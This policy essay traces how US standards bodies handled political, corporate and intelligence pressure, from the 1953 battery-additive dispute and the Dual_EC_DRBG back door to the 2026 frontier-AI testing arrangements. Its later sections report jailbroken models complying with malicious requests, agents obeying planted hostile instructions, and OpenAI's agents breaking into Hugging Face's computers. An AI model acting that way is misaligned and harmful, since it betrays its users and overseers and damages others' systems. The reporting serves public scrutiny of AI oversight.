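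## Can a standards laboratory stay independent of ministers, companies and secret agencies?

Publishing a committee's advice does little good if a minister or a company has influenced the measurements behind it. A standards laboratory is open to this influence because it belongs to a government department, often takes money from people who want its results, and may have to rely on a secret agency that knows more than its own staff. American laboratories have faced pressure from ministers, companies and secret agencies, and have not always resisted it. The Bureau of Standards stood by its tests in 1953 even though the minister in charge of it removed its director. In 2006 the Bureau, by then renamed NIST, approved a suspect cryptographic algorithm, and it did not tell people to stop using it until 2013.

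### A minister and a battery additive

The dispute of 1953 was about a packet of salts for car batteries. When a lead–acid battery discharges, lead sulfate crystals form on its plates, and charging turns them back into active material. Poor charging or storage lets larger crystals grow, which are harder to convert back, until the battery can hardly start an engine. From about 1920, businessmen sold additives that supposedly fixed this. The Bureau first condemned them in 1925, according to the historian Martin (2025).

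In the late 1940s Jess Ritchie, a Californian entrepreneur, began selling a battery additive called AD-X2. Chemical analysis showed a familiar mixture of magnesium and sodium sulfates. But Ritchie insisted that his product was different, and he had many testimonials and the support of Merle Randall, a retired Berkeley chemist who had co-written a standard textbook. The Bureau tested it repeatedly, once with Ritchie's help, and found no effect. Its staff thought customers were happy because Ritchie's instructions told them to clean the battery's posts, top up and stir the liquid, and charge the battery slowly, which would have revived many batteries without any additive.

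The Bureau did such tests for agencies that could act on them, mainly the Federal Trade Commission and the Post Office. The work cost $25,000 in 1952, or 0.05 percent of the Bureau's budget, according to NIST's *Testing Can Be Troublesome*. In February 1953 the Post Office used the results to issue a fraud order that barred Ritchie's company from doing business by mail.

Sinclair Weeks had just become President Eisenhower's commerce secretary, and the Bureau belonged to his department. He had been board chairman of a company that used AD-X2 and liked it. He got the postmaster general to suspend the fraud order, and in late March one of his assistant secretaries asked the Bureau's director, the physicist Allen Astin, to resign. Astin had not yet met Weeks. Weeks complained that the Bureau had "not been sufficiently objective" because it had ignored "the play of the market place". He also thought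 the choice of director was his to make.

The news broke on 31 March, and that day a former president of the American Physical Society telephoned the current one, Enrico Fermi, to ask for a response. Martin recounts in *Acid Test* that dozens of scientific organisations censured the dismissal. Many of the Bureau's technical staff threatened to resign. Members of the visiting committee, the outside body that had inspected the Bureau since its early days, privately urged Weeks to reconsider. At first they had been unsure that Astin was the right director and had thought of using the affair to get someone they liked better.

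On 17 April Weeks announced that Astin could stay while the National Academy of Sciences examined the Bureau's work and its tests of AD-X2. The Bureau still could not make its own case freely. Its *Report on Battery Additives* (1953), dated 16 April, carried a notice that only the Department of Commerce could release it to the public. According to APS News' *In AD-X2 Controversy, Allen Astin and APS Defend Federal Science* (2024), Astin spoke about the Bureau's values to some 500 physicists on 1 May but referred to the dispute only indirectly.

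He had to be more direct in June, when a Senate committee questioned him for two days. Its chairman, Edward Thye, pointed to the many businessmen who had bought the product repeatedly. "Those who have spent this money buying and rebuying can't be all fools, Doctor," he said. Several senators thought the product might have an effect on the road even if none appeared in the laboratory. Astin replied that a laboratory test was more practical, because the staff could control conditions and accurately measure the difference between treated and untreated batteries, while too many other things varied in a fleet of trucks.

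Astin had the better argument but did not persuade the committee, whose final report treated the additive's effectiveness as an open question. The senators had also reasonably asked why so few users had noticed that the product did nothing. Astin said that only market research could answer this, and he would not present his staff's guesses as facts.

The Academy's reports came out in October and supported both the tests and the Bureau's conduct. Astin kept his job until he retired in 1969. However, around the time the reports came out, the Post Office cancelled the fraud order, which let Ritchie go on selling AD-X2. It could not prove that he had meant to deceive anyone, and it cited the Senate committee's doubts.

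Martin calls this a political victory for the scientists, not a victory for their facts, and the dates support him. Weeks backed down within three weeks of the news, six months before the Academy published anything. The Academy's findings probably mattered more afterwards, by giving Weeks a dignified reason to keep a director he had tried to dismiss. Astin's manner also helped, and even Thye said he would like him as a friend. Astin's predecessor, Edward Condon, was an outspoken liberal who had resigned in 1951 under attack from the House Un-American Activities Committee, according to NIST's *Divestiture and Reaffirmation, 1950-1957*. The same senators might have been much less forgiving of Condon.

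### How the Bureau lost its weapons divisions

A separate committee, led by Mervin Kelly of Bell Telephone Laboratories, reviewed the whole Bureau. According to NIST's official history, Astin had written to Weeks in March to seek the Academy's advice on the Bureau's programme, almost a month before Weeks asked for it himself. Weeks did not choose the committee's members. The Academy's president appointed Kelly, and professional societies of physicists, chemists, mathematicians and engineers nominated the other members.

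Physics Today's *The Kelly Committee* summarises the committee's report of 15 October 1953. The members admired the staff but were alarmed that other agencies, mostly the Department of Defense and the Atomic Energy Commission, paid for about five-sixths of the Bureau's work. This outside work had grown more than twentyfold in fifteen years. Staff effort on basic programmes, such as measurement standards and calibration, had fallen from 1,330 man-years in 1950 to 1,032 in 1952.

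Most of the damage came from secret weapons work. Four divisions developed guided missiles and proximity fuses, which set off a shell when it comes near its target. These divisions spent about $20 million in 1953, more than two and a half times the budget for all the basic programmes. They took over rooms from other laboratories, and experienced staff moved to them because promotion was faster there. Secrecy restricted movement around the site. Lee DuBridge, the physicists' representative on the committee, added that the military money had kept Congress from seeing the poor state of the basic programmes.

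Kelly's committee recommended moving the four divisions to the Department of Defense, and Weeks agreed in July, before the full report was ready. About 2,000 people left the Bureau. The visiting committee had recommended the same move in 1952, before Weeks took office, and Astin agreed with it. This suggests the move was not simply a punishment for AD-X2, though NIST's history lists the affair as a partial cause. Two members of Kelly's committee also learned that Britain's National Physical Laboratory had limited its weapons work after the war for similar reasons.

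The members objected to a secret programme so large that the rest of the laboratory had to fit around it, but they did not want to end all military work. They thought that non-weapons research for the armed services and projects for the Atomic Energy Commission made the Bureau stronger.

They also tried to divide authority over product tests. The director would control the technical content, and the secretary would set policy on everything else, such as how the Bureau dealt with the agencies that requested tests. This kept Weeks out of the chemistry and relieved Astin of some political decisions. But the secretary could still discourage an awkward test before it began, and outsiders would find that harder to notice than a dismissal. The committee rejected a proposal to put an administrator above the scientific director, calling it "unworkable". It also wanted the professional societies to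 appoint small groups of advisers to the director, which would give future directors allies outside the government.

### The Commerce Department changes its rules

The department that dismissed Astin later adopted written protections against political interference. Its scientific integrity policy of January 2025 covered all its agencies, including NIST. Under the policy, officials were not to suppress, delay or alter findings for political purposes, or interfere in scientific work without scientific justification. The department removed this language in August 2026 without announcing it. NPR's *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* (2026) found the change by comparing the two versions. The department did not answer NPR's questions. McKenzie's *Science Agencies Pull 'Political Interference' Protections From Scientific Integrity Policies* (2026)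 reports that the National Science Foundation made a similar change.

The Commerce Department's new version, *Scientific Integrity* (2026), took effect on 19 August. It still requires honesty, objectivity and transparency, and it prohibits fabrication, falsification and plagiarism. Where an agency has no procedure of its own, an integrity officer decides whether a complaint deserves an investigation. The secretary chooses this officer, who reports to the deputy secretary. If the complaint goes ahead, the officer picks five department employees to investigate it and then makes the final decision. Complaints against people who work directly under the secretary or deputy secretary go to the department's inspector general instead.

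These rules are better suited to dealing with a scientist who invents data than with a minister who acts against a result he dislikes. In 1953 Weeks tried to remove the man responsible for a finding, but he did not falsify anything, so a complainant today would have to argue that his action breached "objectivity". The 2025 wording would have made that case easier to state.

It is less certain how much protection the department lost. In May 2025, President Trump had already issued Executive Order 14303, which ordered agencies to return to their January 2021 integrity policies until they wrote new ones. The US Geological Survey (USGS) posted a notice about the order that June. The 2025 wording may therefore have had little force for more than a year. A department can also rewrite its own policy at any time, as this one did.

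NPR's story was mainly about the Census Bureau, which had published an unsigned report on voting by non-citizens the day before the change. A separate federal rule requires statistical agencies such as the Census Bureau to keep their data free from undue influence, but NIST is not a statistical agency. In a letter to the commerce secretary dated 14 October, Senator Ron Wyden named NIST among the agencies at risk and asked for answers by 9 November (Wyden 2026). Neither NPR nor Wyden describes a case of officials changing NIST's results.

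### Leaded petrol and company money

Companies can influence a laboratory more quietly than ministers can, through the terms on which they pay for a test. In the early 1920s General Motors was promoting tetraethyl lead, a fuel additive that stopped engines from knocking. Lead was a well-known poison, and the company wanted evidence that exhaust fumes would not harm the public. It paid the US Bureau of Mines, a federal agency that researched fuels and miners' safety, to expose animals to the exhaust.

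The historians David Rosner and Gerald Markowitz describe the terms in *A "Gift of God"?* (1985). In 1923 the Bureau of Mines agreed not to issue its usual progress reports to the press during the tests, for fear of alarming headlines. Stricter terms in 1924 required the Bureau to send its papers to the Ethyl Corporation for comment, criticism and approval before publication. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey had set up the corporation to sell the additive.

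That October, workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey began to hallucinate and have convulsions after breathing tetraethyl lead, and five of them died. Within days the Bureau of Mines released findings that the exhaust posed little danger to the public. Under these terms, readers could not know what the company might have objected to, though the terms do not prove that it changed the animal results or that those results were wrong. The experiments were also too short to reveal slow poisoning over many years.

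In April 1925, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government noticed, according to *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*. He spoke at a federal hearing on 20 May, but a committee of experts appointed by the surgeon general found no good reason for a ban, and sales continued. The first federal limit on lead in petrol to protect health came in December 1973. In *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*, Bridbord and Hanson (2009) describe their work drafting it. The lessons they drew include the importance of advice from independent scientists and of independent, peer-reviewed research.

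The Bureau of Standards had stricter rules about companies. It normally tested commercial products only for other government agencies, left brand names out of its public booklets unless the manufacturers agreed, and did not let manufacturers use its name in advertising. Lyman Briggs made an exception in 1942 for a waterproof paint called Aquella. The man who asked for the test said he had no financial interest in the paint. After one summer the Bureau rated two of the four painted walls "excellent", but by the following May none was still "excellent" and one was "poor".

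New York City's building board published only the early results and approved the paint. Two magazines then praised Aquella, and more than 20,000 people wrote to the Bureau about it. Condon, by then its director, had the Bureau send them a letter explaining that other coatings worked just as well. This upset people who hoped to sell Aquella, and the governor of Georgia took their complaint to Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary and former vice president. Wallace retracted the letter in 1946.

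Nobody had questioned the Bureau's measurements. The company's supporters went over the director's head, as Ritchie did a few years later. Rules about company money therefore give little protection if the minister is willing to take the company's side.

### The NSA and the cipher standard of 1977

Cryptography was harder for the Bureau because the best American experts worked in secret at the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA breaks foreign codes and also protects government communications, so it has reasons to want both strong ciphers for Americans and ciphers that it can break.

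In 1973 the Bureau asked the public for an algorithm to encrypt unclassified government data. IBM offered one, the Bureau asked the NSA to evaluate it, and a revised version became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. DES scrambled data with a secret key of 56 binary digits, or bits, which allows 2<sup>56</sup> keys, about 72 quadrillion. An attacker can find the right key by trying them all, and each bit removed from the key halves the work. An earlier IBM cipher had used 128 bits. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University estimated that a machine costing $20 million could search all the DES keys in about a day. Critics also worried about the tables central to the cipher, because IBM and the NSA would not explain how the designers had chosen them.

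In 1978 a Senate committee reported that the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient and had indirectly helped with the tables. The critics were right about the key. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in under three days. But they were wrong about the tables, which resisted remarkably well a powerful new method of attack published in 1990 by two Israeli cryptographers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir. One of IBM's designers later confirmed that the company had known of the method in 1974 and had kept quiet about it at the NSA's request.

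The NSA gave the National Bureau of Standards a cipher with good substitution tables and a short key. The Bureau had too few cryptographers to judge which parts of the NSA's advice to take.

In 1984 President Reagan gave the NSA a leading role in protecting government computers, including some that held no classified information. Congress tried to settle which agency was in charge with the Computer Security Act of 1987, which made the Bureau responsible for security standards for unclassified federal systems. The Act also told the Bureau to use the NSA's technical advice where appropriate, and it created an outside advisory board on computer security and privacy. In 1989 the two agencies agreed to set up a joint working group, with three members from each, to review cryptographic proposals before they were made public. The civilian laboratory was formally in charge, but the NSA had far more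 experts and could object early. According to NIST, a 2002 law kept the main arrangement, including a duty to consult agencies such as the NSA.

### A random-number generator with a possible back door

In 2006 NIST published a standard with four methods of generating random numbers, which computers need to make secret keys. One of the methods, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA. Anyone who can predict a generator's output can work out the keys and read the messages they protect.

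The method uses two points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a kind of curve on which mathematicians can add points together and multiply a point by a whole number. Working backwards from the result to the number is practically impossible if the curve is large enough. The standard printed the values of P and Q for everyone to use. In simplified form, the generator holds a secret number *s* and repeats two steps:

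1. It multiplies Q by *s*, takes the horizontal coordinate of the result, drops 16 bits and releases the rest as its output.
2. It multiplies P by *s* and takes the horizontal coordinate of that result as the next secret number.

Suppose whoever chose the points knows a number *e* for which P = *e*Q. From one output, this person can recover the point *s*Q by trying all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits. Multiplying that point by *e* gives *e*(*s*Q) = *s*(*e*Q) = *s*P, which contains the next secret number. The person can then predict everything the generator produces from then on. Other people cannot do this because they cannot find *e*.

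Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out at a cryptography conference in August 2007. They did not claim that the NSA knew *e*, and nobody has publicly proved that it did. The standard did not explain where the points came from, so NIST could not rule this out, but it left the method in place.

In September 2013, newspaper reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, suggested that the NSA had deliberately weakened a cryptographic standard. Within days, NIST advised people to stop using the standard's Dual_EC_DRBG algorithm and reopened the standard for comment. According to Kelsey (2015), a NIST cryptographer, NIST released a draft description of its methods and requested an outside review the following February. It removed the algorithm from its draft standard in April 2014.

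### What the reviewers recommended in 2014

The request for a review went to NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, the successor to the visiting committee that had lobbied Weeks. The committee had already planned to look at how NIST developed cryptographic standards, according to the *VCAT Subcommittee on Cybersecurity Report to the VCAT* (2014). It convened a panel of experts, including the cryptographers Ronald Rivest and Bart Preneel, and asked each expert for a separate report. Separate reports avoided the problem with the reactor committee's 1956 letter, a joint text that had hidden how far the members disagreed. The visiting committee discussed the findings at a public meeting on 14 July, and the minutes list reporters among those present (NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, 2014).

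The experts found that "several shortcomings and procedural weaknesses" led NIST to include the algorithm even though cryptographers had already raised concerns. According to Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find* (2014), the main causes were that NIST lacked expertise in some areas of cryptography and trusted the NSA too much.

The visiting committee's report, *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), advised NIST to hire more cryptographers, work more closely with universities and industry, and document its decisions openly. NIST could still ask for the NSA's advice, but it had to be able to "assess it and reject it when warranted", either with its own staff or with help from cryptographers outside the government (quoted in Laurie, 2014, *VCAT report on NIST's process review*). The committee also wanted NIST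 to seek changes to the legal requirement to consult the NSA where that requirement got in the way of good standards. NIST (2015) reported that it had changed its investments and procedures in response.

### Which protections worked?

A laboratory's own expertise did most to prevent wrong answers. The Bureau had been testing battery additives for more than twenty years when Ritchie appeared, so its staff could disagree with a distinguished chemist. NIST's staff in 2006 were much less able to disagree with the NSA about elliptic curves. But expertise could not protect Astin's job, because the people he had to convince did not trust laboratory tests.

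Because NIST had published the standard, Shumow and Ferguson were able to find a mistake that NIST had missed, using only the text. Publication alone was not enough, because NIST took no action for six years after their warning and changed course only when the press took an interest. It might have acted sooner if it had been required to answer serious technical objections in public.

Outside review worked well both times, although it came after the harm. In 2014 NIST had some say over who reviewed it, because its director appoints the visiting committee, but the experts were still critical. They had their reputations to protect, and each had to sign a separate report. A review under the 2026 integrity policy has neither advantage, because employees chosen by the department carry it out.

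Moving the weapons divisions out is the hardest protection to judge, because we cannot know how the Bureau would have developed if they had stayed. The move removed a secret programme larger than the Bureau's ordinary work, but it did not reduce the influence of the NSA, which came mainly from the agency's knowledge and the Bureau's duty to consult it.

### Does independence cost a laboratory its influence?

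Some officials would say that a laboratory can be too independent, because secret agencies may stop sharing what they know and departments may take their money elsewhere. There is some evidence for both worries. Without the NSA's help, the DES tables might have been open to an attack that no university would know about for another thirteen years. Kelly's committee found that only military funds kept the Bureau's betatron running. Congress had paid to build this machine, which produced high-energy X-rays for research, but never to operate it.

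Leaving the Commerce Department might also have had drawbacks. Gaylord Harnwell, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, suggested in June 1953 that the Bureau should become a separate agency if commercial pressure continued. Kelly's committee considered moving the Bureau but concluded that no other place in the government would suit it better.

The choice of a successor to DES suggests that a standards laboratory can stay independent without losing much. In 1997 NIST invited cryptographers worldwide to submit ciphers, and it accepted fifteen the following year. The competitors then spent about two years trying to break one another's designs in public. The NSA gave advice, as did many others, and NIST published its reasons for choosing a Belgian design, which became the Advanced Encryption Standard in 2001. Two years later the NSA approved it for protecting top secret information.

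NIST therefore already knew how to handle the NSA's advice when it accepted Dual_EC_DRBG five years later. But it had not made the open method a habit, perhaps because a random-number generator attracted much less attention than a new national cipher. The method also works only when outsiders can study the subject themselves. Any cryptographer with a computer could attack the fifteen ciphers, but nobody without a clearance can repeat a classified test. This limitation matters more now that the NSA helps test AI models.

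## Who tests frontier AI in the United States, and who advises on it?

As of early December 2026, several US bodies share the work of testing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and none is clearly in charge. A small centre inside NIST tests the models, but officials told it in June to stop publishing its assessments. The director of the NSA decides which models are good enough at hacking that the government wants to see them early. A temporary task force under the director of national intelligence coordinates policy and has ordered a council of presidential advisers to study the risks. None of these bodies can stop a company from releasing a model, although the Commerce Department used other means to block two of Anthropic's models earlier in the year.

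| Body | Led by | Task | Power to forbid | Who sees its findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's testing centre (CAISSI) | Arvind Raman, acting | Test models before and after release | None | Officials and developers; also the public until June 2026 |
| TRAINS taskforce | The NIST centre | Coordinate tests and risk assessments across agencies | None | The agencies that take part |
| Classified benchmarking | The NSA director | Decide which models count as "covered" | None | Officials; developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
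| Super Intelligence Force | Jay Clayton | Coordinate policy and oversee the White House Accord | None of its own | The White House |
| President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology | David Sacks, for the risk study | Report on the risks of AI | None | The Force and the president |

The president or his appointees chose the people in charge of all five, and he is free to reject what they tell him.

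### A testing centre with three names

The Biden administration set up the centre as the US AI Safety Institute. Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. By mid-October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that uses Trump's preferred term for AI. Its daily work has changed less. The staff run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do, and have done so since the Biden years, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

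No law requires developers to hand over their models, so the centre depends on voluntary agreements. NIST made the first of these with Anthropic and OpenAI, which agreed to let it test their major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), those agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests and did not cover other frontier developers.

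On 5 May 2026 NIST announced agreements with three more companies, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models not yet released, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give the testers a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, so that they can see what the model could do for a criminal who bypassed the safeguards. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

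The centre chairs an interagency group called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), formed in November 2024. Its original members came from the Department of Defense (including the NSA), the Department of Energy and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part. They develop new tests together and join in "red-teaming", which means deliberately trying to make a model do something harmful.

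TRAINS provides some of the help that the older committees gave the Bureau of Standards. Members from the weapons laboratories know which answers about a pathogen or a warhead are dangerous, which a computer scientist at NIST may not. But all the members come from federal agencies and their laboratories, so they cannot provide an outside check on the government.

Before June 2026 the centre published some of its evaluations. One of them, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models on 19 sets of test problems. The best American model solved over 20 percent more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When the staff used a common "jailbreak", a way of wording a request to get round a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent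 of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. In a simulated office, agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey hostile instructions planted to divert them from their work.

These figures were useful to any company choosing a model, and they also suited the government. Trump's AI Action Plan had directed the centre to publish evaluations of Chinese models, and Lutnick announced that the report showed "American AI dominates". His enthusiasm doesn't show how he would have treated an equally bad report on an American company.

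The tests are still immature, especially for agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in many steps without a person directing each one. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist joining the University of California, Berkeley, gives the example of an agent that books a flight. Testers used to check only whether it had booked the right flight, so they could easily miss a serious mistake along the way. In the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, he says there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world.

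The centre receives $10 million a year. The Associated Press puts this at about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, while Transformer says the British institute has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. The American centre has strong staff, including Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend. But developers have no legal obligation to act on the centre's findings.

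### Two departures in four months

The centre has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, took the job and lost it four days later. The Associated Press says he was fired. The Wall Street Journal says the White House abruptly asked him to resign, and that some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic (republished by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*). The Department of Defense had recently labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic had sued.

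Chris Fall, a former head of the Department of Energy's Office of Science, took over the same month. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that he resigned in July after three months. A Commerce Department official said that everyone had understood that his appointment was temporary, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. In November the centre still had no permanent director.

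Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has run the centre in the meantime, so he has two jobs, as Lyman Briggs did in 1939. As a laboratory director, he has more standing in Washington than a newcomer would, and he can lend the centre people and equipment. But he also has to run the rest of NIST, and as an acting head he is in a weak position to argue with the White House about what his staff may publish.

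### Why did the centre stop publishing?

Unnamed people told the Wall Street Journal that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials had told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while they carried out an executive order that Trump had signed on 2 June. The instruction came in the second week of June or shortly before. A White House spokeswoman told the paper that numerous agencies were contributing to Trump's AI policy and that Cairncross was doing excellent work, but did not explain the halt.

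Some officials thought that Cairncross and his allies really wanted more control over the evaluation of models. Others were annoyed with him because they believed the executive order gave a new group the work that the centre was already doing. In May the Commerce Department had already taken down a section of its website announcing the centre's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The Wall Street Journal reports that White House officials told the department to do so.

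A short pause was defensible because the executive order created a classified threshold for hacking ability, and a published evaluation might have revealed which models were above it. That risk does not explain why the halt lasted so long or why it covered model assessments in general. Officials had finished the main rules under the order by early August, and members of Congress began asking that month why the reports had stopped. As late as 8 November, the Associated Press reported that the centre had ceased to publish.

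Other parts of the government have found a way to publish test results. In November, Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, released a report on its covert tests of four chatbots but withheld the prompts and methods that had got past their safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

The classified threshold comes from section 3 of the order, whose full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

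The opening lines gave three officials 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the system. They were the Treasury secretary; the secretary of war (the administration's title for the defense secretary), acting through the director of the NSA; and the homeland security secretary, acting through CISA, the civilian agency for cyber defence. The three had to consult several others, including the commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST.

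Clause (a) required them to develop a classified way to measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes this determination after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Department of War. NIST's director is not on this shorter list, so NIST has a say in designing the system but no named role in setting that level.

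The Computer Security Act of 1987 had done the opposite for computer security standards, putting the civilian laboratory in charge with the NSA as adviser. The NSA knows far more than NIST about attacking computers, and that knowledge is needed to judge what a model could do to a real network. But outsiders pointed out the flaw in the 2006 random-number generator, and they cannot examine a classified benchmark.

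The clause is also limited to hacking. TRAINS looks at biological, chemical and nuclear dangers as well, but a model that was exceptionally helpful to someone making a pathogen would fall below the threshold if its hacking ability were ordinary.

Clause (b) called for a voluntary framework, designed with the developers, under which they could do three things:

- ask the government whether a model they are building is covered
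- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", with protection for trade secrets and confidential information
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure

The 30-day period ends when a model is released to trusted partners, and the public may have to wait longer. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, criticized the choice of partners, warning that the government could use this kind of power against companies in conflict with the administration.

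Under clause (c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for a new model. Trump had little choice about this. As Just Security explains, to impose such a requirement he would have needed a new law, or an existing one that plausibly gave him the power, and the order relies on neither.

The order provided no new funding, and the Congressional Research Service says the order does not make clear who should do technical work such as developing the benchmark. The NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, though he did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

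Hospitals in the 1930s could read the radiation committee's limit and check their own X-ray rooms against it, but officials decide how much to tell AI developers about the NSA's threshold. One advantage of this secrecy is that a company cannot easily adjust a model to score just under the threshold. The disadvantage is that a company may not know until late in its work whether the government will regard a model as covered.

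### An unclassified framework that stayed private

A White House official confirmed in early August that the framework was finished, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The order classified the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, which many people expected to read. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the official told reporters that the government was not going to "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified.

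On 4 August, White House staff went through the document with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Companies that were not invited learned of it from the press. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026), much of the industry did not know which models the rules covered or who the trusted partners would be. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that allied governments could not tell whether any of them would qualify as partners.

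People briefed on the meeting leaked some of the contents to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They said a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, with no clear definition of the last two criteria. During the 30-day review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with a detailed log of everyone who used it. Officials from several offices would take part, and they encouraged companies to submit models as close to final as possible.

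The framework excludes open models, which anyone can download and run. This is a large exception because a developer cannot recall an open model once people have copies. If an open model matched the hacking ability of a covered one, the government would have more reason to see it before release, but no process under the framework for doing so. The exclusion probably reflects the value that many companies and researchers place on open models, and the difficulty of restricting them after release.

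By September, even the participants were unsure how parts of the system worked. A later Axios *Scoop* (2026) lists open questions about who reviews the models, how a company should approach the government and what counts as covered. One person described the definition of a frontier model as, in effect, the government telling companies that they would know when they were making one.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) names as defendants that office, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. The group argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* that the administration has retaliated against AI companies before and should not expect the public's blind trust.

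The government handed over 132 pages in September. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, received a copy and found the framework only "very partly" revealed (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). Cairncross's office later declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner asked which models it covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing them with other governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*).

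### Is the scheme really voluntary?

Critics on both the right and the left have adopted a phrase in Conner's title. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, argued on 26 June that the order had in practice created an involuntary approval system. The government had just revoked public access to Fable, Anthropic's newest model, and OpenAI was limiting GPT-5.6 to a few American companies at the government's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, on the left, likewise calls the framework voluntary "in name only".

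The order gives no power to do these things. Transformer reports that the government restricted two Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos, with export controls, which are legal limits on sending technology abroad that the Commerce Department already administered. The government therefore has other ways to hurt a company that declines to join the framework, and most large companies will probably cooperate.

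NIST's centre had little to do with those decisions. Its staff seem to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities. But Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle among people with influence over the president, including Sacks, several business leaders and the White House chief of staff. The centre could not publish its test results, so outsiders cannot tell whether they supported or undercut the decision.

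The Congressional Research Service raises the opposite concern, that dangerous models could escape review if major developers refuse to take part, if officials define covered models too narrowly, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. Both concerns may be justified, because the government has strong informal power over a few large American companies and much less over everyone else.

### The Super Intelligence Force

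In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy. Clayton's task force, which Trump calls the Super Intelligence Force, first met on 15 October. The broadcaster CNA reports that the White House set it up for 120 days, which would run until 12 February 2027.

Clayton leads the Force with three other officials, each of whom has a committee. Emil Michael, the Defense Department's technology chief, has the committee on reporting and response, Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, has the one on critical infrastructure, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has the one on law enforcement and responsibility. The Force cannot punish anyone, and Clayton said the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with wrongdoing by AI companies.

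Michael's committee may turn out to be the most useful. He is to work out how AI laboratories should warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Axios reported in September that the industry had no formal process for reporting incidents and that the August framework contained no public standard for doing so, even after OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

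The Force looks more like a cabinet committee than like the expert committees of earlier decades. Its four leaders are all officials, so it is probably exempt from the Federal Advisory Committee Act and can meet in private. Officials can also act on their decisions, which Briggs's committee could not do.

According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the Force commissioned a report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology on AI risk in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and "dual-use" applications (those with both peaceful and harmful uses); and "model control and accountability". This assignment is clearer than the Uranium Committee's and covers more than the NSA's threshold.

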